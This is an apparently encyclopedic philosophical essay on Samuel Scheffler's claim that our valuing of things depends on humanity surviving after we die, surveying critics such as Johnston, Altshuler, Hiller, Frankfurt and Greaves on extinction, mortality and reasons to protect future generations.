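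To support this, Timmerman borrows a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more good years, but you would lose all your memories and have a very different character. It seems reasonable to dread the treatment even if you would be better off taking it. Similarly, someone could regret having to become a person with quite different aims while recognizing that the new life would be good.

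### Alvy Singer's homework

The sun will not support life on earth for ever, and the universe will eventually become uninhabitable. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* (1977), the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor assures him this won't happen for billions of years. The joke raises a difficulty for Scheffler. If the end of humanity soon after our deaths would make much of what we do seem pointless, why doesn't its end in the distant future do the same?

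The question is easy to answer for activities whose value lies mainly in benefits to later people. A cure for cancer found in two hundred years will save many people if humanity lasts for another million years, and nobody if humanity has already died out. The question is harder for activities such as historical research, whose value doesn't consist mainly in such benefits. Scheffler is inclined to think that their value also depends on human history continuing, so he has to explain how they can have value when that history is certain to end eventually.

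Scheffler takes it as a fact that distant extinction doesn't usually trouble us. We seem to need humanity to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after our deaths, but we don't insist that it last forever. He isn't sure we have a reason for this. He speculates that we simply don't know how to think about billions of years, because we judge what matters in our daily lives on a far smaller scale.

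But if that is the explanation, it does little to justify our calm. Someone who grasped what billions of years meant might agree with Alvy. It also leaves unclear how long humanity must have left for us to stay calm. A thousand years is easier to imagine than a billion, yet most people would probably carry on as usual if they knew that humanity had only a thousand years left. In his reply to the commentators, Scheffler wrote, "I do not claim to have a solution to the Alvy Singer problem."

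Wolf draws the opposite lesson from the film. Alvy has ample time and reason to do useful homework even though humanity will end one day, and she thinks people who knew the end was near would likewise have time and reason to do worthwhile things. Her argument is more sensible than arguing in reverse, from the pointlessness of life in an infertile world to the conclusion that Alvy was right, because we are much surer that homework is worth doing now than we are about what would be worth doing in an infertile world.

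### Johnston's Ponzi argument

Johnston tries to show that one version of Scheffler's view would make every human life worthless. He distinguishes two claims. The weaker claim is that the idea that things matter now is under threat unless humanity has a future. The stronger claim adds that this future must include some value-laden lives, which are lives of wholehearted engagement in things people value.

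Johnston isn't sure that Scheffler would accept the stronger claim, but he thinks it is hard to stop at the weaker one. He imagines humanity surviving only as warring crime families spread across the galaxy, or as docile food for aliens, and finds these prospects at least as demoralizing as extinction. If being demoralized by extinction is evidence that we need a future, then being demoralized by these prospects is equally good evidence that we need a certain kind of future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* surveyed 183 Americans and found that those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction worse, which hints at the same attitude.

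The argument against the stronger claim works backwards from the end of humanity:

1. People can live value-laden lives only if some later people do.
2. Humanity will come to an end, so there will be a last generation.
3. Nobody comes after the last generation, so its members do not live value-laden lives.
4. The generation before it has only the last generation after it, so its members don't live value-laden lives either.
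5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, so nobody has ever lived a value-laden life.

Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when it runs out of new recruits. If value worked this way, our lives could have it only if humanity went on for ever. Humanity will certainly end, so our lives would have no value. Since that conclusion is absurd, Johnston rejects the premise that value works this way.

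The weaker claim avoids this result because it requires only that there be people after us. The second-to-last generation would meet that requirement even if the last generation lived badly. If we require humanity to continue for some longer period, such as two hundred years, only the activities of people who live in the last two hundred years would be at risk of losing their value.

Scheffler could also avoid the argument by treating dependence as a matter of degree. Later valuable lives might add to the value of ours without being necessary for it. The last generation would have less valuable lives than their ancestors, but they would still have friendships and could relieve one another's pain. The argument would then fail at its third step. This fits the lectures reasonably well, since Scheffler often says that things would matter less and gives examples of things that would still matter.

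Johnston needs a different objection to the weaker claim, so he appeals to joy. People enjoy eating, talking with friends, making love, listening to music and telling stories. He thinks this joy is a proper response to the value of these activities, whether or not humanity has a future. He also mentions the value of helping people in distress now and of being thankful for what human beings have already had. Horror at the approaching end would no doubt mute such feelings in the last generation, but Johnston thinks they would still be appropriate.

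Theo Faron, in James's novel, seldom manages to enjoy his books and wine, but he is no counterexample to Johnston's view, because Johnston can say that Faron is failing to respond to something good. To answer Johnston, Scheffler would have to show that the wine had become less worth enjoying. His suggestion about the place of such pleasures in a chain of generations is too speculative to show that. He has a better case with the books, if part of the point of studying them is to pass them on to later generations.

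## Whether humanity's survival matters more to us than our own

Everyone now alive will be dead before long, and we all know it, but Scheffler observes that nobody treats this as an emergency or counts it among the world's major problems. Many people are terrified of dying, but few conclude that their work is pointless because they will die. If the afterlife conjecture is true, many would conclude that much of their work was pointless on learning that no more people would ever be born. Scheffler infers that in certain respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of everyone we love.

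He reaches the same conclusion by comparing the two kinds of afterlife. Most people who don't believe in a personal afterlife seem to manage perfectly well. They choose careers, fall in love and get upset when things go wrong, even though some people have thought that nothing would matter without a personal afterlife. Scheffler doubts that people would manage so well without a collective afterlife.

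Scheffler concludes that our ability to go on valuing things depends more on our confidence that humanity will survive than on any confidence that we will. He does not claim that we would generally give up our lives for humanity, or that we work harder to protect future people than to protect ourselves. He thinks his conclusion surprises us because we take humanity's survival for granted and so never find out how we would react to losing that confidence. He wants to compare how we feel about our own deaths now with how we would feel about extinction if we were just as certain of it.

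### Oxygen and the Big Bang

Nothing would matter to us without oxygen, because we would be dead, but nobody would say oxygen matters more to us than our own lives. Scheffler raises this problem himself and points to two differences. Humanity's survival also matters to us in its own right, and we would see its approaching end as a reason to lose interest in our activities, whereas a mineral deficiency would only cause us to lose interest.

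Johnston objects in Boston Review that if a necessary condition of our valuing things matters more to us than the things themselves, then so does the Big Bang, which is absurd. Such conditions get their importance from what they make possible. Johnston thinks we cannot straightforwardly compare this derivative importance with the importance that our friends and children have for us directly. To make the comparison, we would have to know how much humanity's survival matters to us in its own right.

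Scheffler's reply distinguishes extinction from the Big Bang, but it does not justify the comparison. Suppose a woman runs a village choir. The choir matters to her in its own right, and if it were about to close for good, she would have reason to stop choosing music, raising money and training young singers. Her brother's death would give her no reason to think these activities less worthwhile. The choir therefore has both features Scheffler mentions, but she would give it up at once to save her brother. Scheffler could answer that the choir matters more to her in one respect, because more of her activities depend on it. That is true, but then "matters more in one respect" means only that more depends on it.

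### Other explanations of the difference

Surprise may partly explain why extinction would upset us more than our own deaths do. We grow up knowing that we will die, whereas most people in the infertility scenario grew up believing that humanity would continue. Scheffler accepts that a change of expectations can be a great shock, as it would be for someone who believed he was immortal and learned in middle age that he wasn't. But he predicts that people who had always known they were the last generation would also lack confidence, and if he is right, surprise can't be the whole explanation.

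Altshuler makes the deeper objection that our projects are adaptations to mortality. We choose things that we can do in a normal lifetime, or that others can take over when we die. Because we chose these projects knowing we would die, it is not surprising that this knowledge leaves them intact. To find out whether our own survival matters less to us than humanity's, we would have to ask how immortal beings would react to becoming mortal. An immortal who was trying to sail around the universe, or to record the extinction of every star, would have to give up. Altshuler concludes that we can say the collective afterlife matters to us, but not that it matters more than our own survival.

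Johnston makes a similar point about the people we love. We love them knowing that they will die, so unless they die early, we have already partly come to terms with their deaths. We don't think of humanity as having a familiar life span, so its end would be a different kind of catastrophe, even if future strangers mattered to us less than our friends do.

Scheffler's best answer to both critics is his prediction about people who have always known that they are the last generation. But if our projects can adapt to our own mortality, perhaps they can also adapt to the end of the species. A child born into the last generation would still inherit schools, professions and ambitions designed for a world with a future, so a fairer test would be a society that had known the date of its end for a thousand years and had developed activities to suit the time remaining. It is hard to predict how wholeheartedly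 its last members would pursue those activities.

Another explanation is that extinction would end society, whereas ordinary deaths do not threaten it. Scheffler agrees but thinks this only redescribes what disturbs us. Nobody in the infertility scenario dies early, so the only difference from ordinary life is that no new people come into existence. This must be what we mind when we mind the end of society.

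That reply assumes the living would be no worse off in other ways, but they might be. The last people to grow old would have nobody to produce their food or nurse them. Expecting this, they might be less willing to support their elders, who might in turn do less for theirs, until everyone suffered. Scheffler grants that this is part of the explanation. To isolate the rest, he imagines caregiver robots that keep the last generation comfortable. If an old age without carers were the only problem, people with such robots could face extinction as calmly as we now face our own deaths. Scheffler finds this impossible to believe. His only evidence is intuition, but a reliable robot would do little to console someone who had hoped for grandchildren.

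### Egoism and individualism

Scheffler says that our reaction to the prospect of extinction shows the limits of our egoism. Wolf and Frankfurt, according to Johnston, reply that it shows we have self-regarding reasons to want humanity to survive. If that prospect would leave you unable to value your own life, you have a reason to hope that humanity survives, even if you care about nobody else. Johnston adds that this reason may not extend very far. If your peace of mind requires only a few more generations, you could accept disastrous global warming after that on purely self-regarding grounds.

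Scheffler answered that little depends on the word "egoism". He finds it remarkable how vulnerable we are to the fate of people we will never meet. He had already partly agreed with Wolf and Frankfurt in the lectures, where he says that we have overlooked our dependence on other people more than we have overlooked our altruism.

Scheffler treats this dependence as a limit to our individualism, which he distinguishes from egoism. Egoism concerns how strong our self-interested motives are compared with our other motives. Individualism is limited because even people who value solitary pursuits do so within a human history that they assume will continue. He finds a similar dependence in believers' hopes for a personal afterlife. They want to survive, but they also want to see the people they have lost and to live in a world where justice is done. He is not sure that an eternity alone would have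 much appeal.

Frankfurt accepts that there is a limit to individualism but denies that it implies any concern for other people for their own sake. According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife*, he asks what would happen if we had no contemporaries, and concludes that much of what we care about would lose its importance then too. In his view, we need there to be people who are in some way aware of us, now or in the future. He suggests that evolution explains why we want future people to share our values or at least appreciate our work. Scheffler has an answer to this in his lectures, where he says that an evolutionary explanation of parental love would not show that it isn't really love.

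Altshuler goes further than Frankfurt and argues that our concern for the collective afterlife is largely a concern for our own survival. Most of us want to leave traces that express who we were, such as children, works of art or other people's memories, rather than traces that merely outlast us, such as hair samples or nail clippings. Altshuler combines this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that survival consists in connections between experiences and is a matter of degree. Death breaks the direct connections, such as your remembering tomorrow what you did today, but other people will still remember you, think thoughts that you influenced and act on your advice. If Parfit is right, these indirect connections give you a modest kind of survival, which depends on there being later people. Altshuler adds that even if Parfit is wrong about survival, the wish to leave traces may still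 be what makes us care about later people.

This explains well why a novelist wants future readers. It explains less convincingly why the rest of us care about humanity, since most of our traces will be gone in a few generations. If people learned that nobody would remember them or be influenced by them after their deaths, but that humanity would flourish for a million years, most would presumably still find this far better than extinction. Metz can explain this preference because he thinks we are attached to humanity itself. Altshuler can accept it, since he allows that we may also have reasons of this kind, but it counts against making personal survival the main reason we care about humanity.

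### The missing fourth case

Hiller argues that Scheffler's comparison is fallacious. In the infertility scenario, the people now alive die and no new people replace them. If this combination is a catastrophe, we still don't know which of the two losses is worse. To find out, we need to consider four possible worlds, depending on whether present people live on indefinitely and whether new generations keep coming. Hiller illustrates Scheffler's reasoning with invented values for three of them:

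| | New generations keep coming | No new generations |
|---|---|---|
| **Present people live on indefinitely** | 11,000 | ? |
| **Present people die at a normal age** | 10,000 (the world as it is) | 100 (the infertility scenario) |

If we start with both kinds of survival and lose our own, the value falls by 1,000. If we then lose future generations too, it falls by another 9,900. This would mean that future generations matter to us almost ten times as much as our own indefinite survival, but only if the value of having both is the sum of the values of having each. Hiller gives an example where it isn't. Someone crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both kinds of fruit is worth 110, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0, because the traveller dies. Subtracting in the same order would make the oranges worth 100 and the apples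 only 10. But the traveller could survive just as well on the apples alone, so losing either kind of fruit is a minor problem as long as the other remains.

The world with a question mark corresponds to having only the apples. If we valued it at 10,500, we would rather live on without successors than die and have them, and the other three numbers could stay the same. Hiller suspects that many people, perhaps most, would choose this world over the actual one. He also thinks Scheffler makes too much of our calm about death. Our deaths provide no single occasion for mass hysteria, but almost every death causes grief, and some people who campaign for longer lives do consider human mortality a catastrophe. Some people might turn down an indefinitely long life because they expect it to become tedious, but that would not show that they care more about future people.

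One might reply that fruit is only a means to staying alive, whereas people matter in themselves and are not interchangeable. Hiller answers that this supports his view, because we would not think it a tragedy if different but equally happy future people came to exist, but we would not accept a substitute for a friend.

Scheffler could also reply that we can't be immortal, so what matters is what we value as people who are going to die. This protects his claim that mortals like us depend on future generations. But it gives up the idea that future generations matter more to us at a deeper level, since we might depend on them only because we die. Scheffler comes close to conceding this when he discusses religious believers. He says it may be correct that, to be secure in valuing our lives, we must believe in either a personal or a collective afterlife. If either would do, our dependence on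 the collective afterlife doesn't show that it matters more to us than a personal one would.

Hiller cites two bodies of existing research. In the first, economists and psychologists have found that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, and our consumer choices and carbon emissions suggest the same. Some researchers, however, think we discount future generations much as we discount benefits within our own generation. In the second, psychologists study "generativity", a concern for later generations that Erik Erikson described in 1950 and thought especially common in later life. Neither body of research settles Scheffler's comparison. Discounting studies measure how much people will give up for later benefits, whereas Scheffler asks what would happen to their other values if there were no later people. Hiller accepts that our everyday choices may not reveal our deeper values.

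### Choosing between ourselves and humanity

Scheffler offers a more direct test, a choice between two options. In the first, you die sooner, but humanity survives long after you. In the second, you live longer, but everyone else dies immediately and you spend your remaining years alone on earth. Scheffler would choose the first without hesitation. He takes this to show that we not only depend more on humanity's survival than on our own, but would sometimes be more motivated to secure it.

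He admits, however, that the choice is weak evidence of altruism, because he would rather die along with everyone else than be the last person on earth. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, therefore suggested a variant in which the second option is to live to old age, with humanity dying out when you die. Anyone who still chooses to die sooner cannot be doing so to avoid being alone.

Kolodny's variant doesn't specify how much sooner you would die, and giving up a week is very different from giving up forty years. If you choose to live longer, billions of people also die, including your friends, so you might choose to die sooner to save them rather than for the sake of future generations. Combining the variant with the infertility scenario would remove this second problem. You could either die ten years early so that humanity survives, or live out your life in a world where nobody else dies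 early but no more children are born. We might learn something about how much people care about humanity's survival from how many years they would give up.

Johnston wants a test that includes the people we love. He complains that Scheffler makes us imagine the end of humanity vividly but mentions our loved ones' deaths only as a consequence of everybody dying. Suppose instead that everyone you care about is in a high-security prison, and that bombs will destroy it in sixty minutes. If you save them, they will live normal lives, but a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after the last of them dies. Many people would presumably save the prisoners.

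But Johnston thinks this test is unfair too, because future people would vastly outnumber the prisoners, so even a little benevolence towards each of them might decide the matter. He therefore makes the groups more equal in size. In his new case, you belong to a tribe that has become infertile and that includes half of humanity and everyone you know. If the tribe is destroyed now, the other half will restore the population in about four generations, and humanity will last for another three. Johnston asks how much those extra generations would matter to you if they required the death of everyone you cared about. He doesn't know what he would choose, and he suspects that people's predictions about themselves would be flattering, so he concludes that imaginary cases stop being useful at about the point where they become fair.

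Saving the prisoners would not refute Scheffler's narrow claim, since they face a violent early death and his claim is about ordinary mortality. But if we would save them, it is misleading to say without qualification that strangers' existence matters more to us than the survival of the people we love.

### Reasons to protect future people

Scheffler thinks that recognizing our dependence on future generations should change how we think about protecting them. If we need future people in order to value our own lives, protecting them is an opportunity for us as well as a duty that the powerful owe to the powerless, which is how philosophers usually describe it. We are also fortunate to have some control over whether future people exist, because we can do something about climate change and nuclear proliferation. We have no such control over surviving our own deaths. Scheffler adds that belief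 in a personal afterlife may be dangerous if it makes people too ready to accept the end of life on earth.

In *Why worry about future generations?* (2018), Scheffler develops this into four kinds of reasons. Reasons of interest arise because the value of many of our activities depends on humanity's survival. Reasons of love come from our love of humanity, which would make its destruction distressing. Reasons of valuation concern other things we value that would disappear with us, such as beautiful singing, close friendships and hilarious jokes. Reasons of reciprocity arise because future people depend on us and we depend on them. Scheffler leaves some room for beneficence, but thinks that some of our strongest reasons come from what we already value. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2021), he suggests that these reasons could reinforce moral motives that may be too weak by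 themselves.

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that this is very different from the utilitarian account Scheffler wants to improve on. That account starts from the number of people who may yet live, about ten quadrillion on what she considers a fairly conservative estimate, and holds that the welfare of each matters equally. Compared with this, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to protect humanity because it makes one feel better about one's own life while hanging out the laundry. Scheffler rejects that reading of reasons of interest. He says we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing to the other reasons. She also thinks reasons of love and valuation mostly describe the fact that we care. Someone who asks why we should worry about future generations could just as well ask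 why we should love humanity.

This objection is serious if Scheffler is trying to persuade people who don't care about the future at all, but less so if he is addressing people who haven't noticed that the things they care about need a future. Someone who loves string quartets may never have considered that extinction would end them. Johnston's worry that self-interest extends only a few generations ahead also doesn't apply to reasons of valuation. A music lover's peace of mind may require only another hundred years of humanity, but he can still want people to be playing Haydn a thousand years from now.
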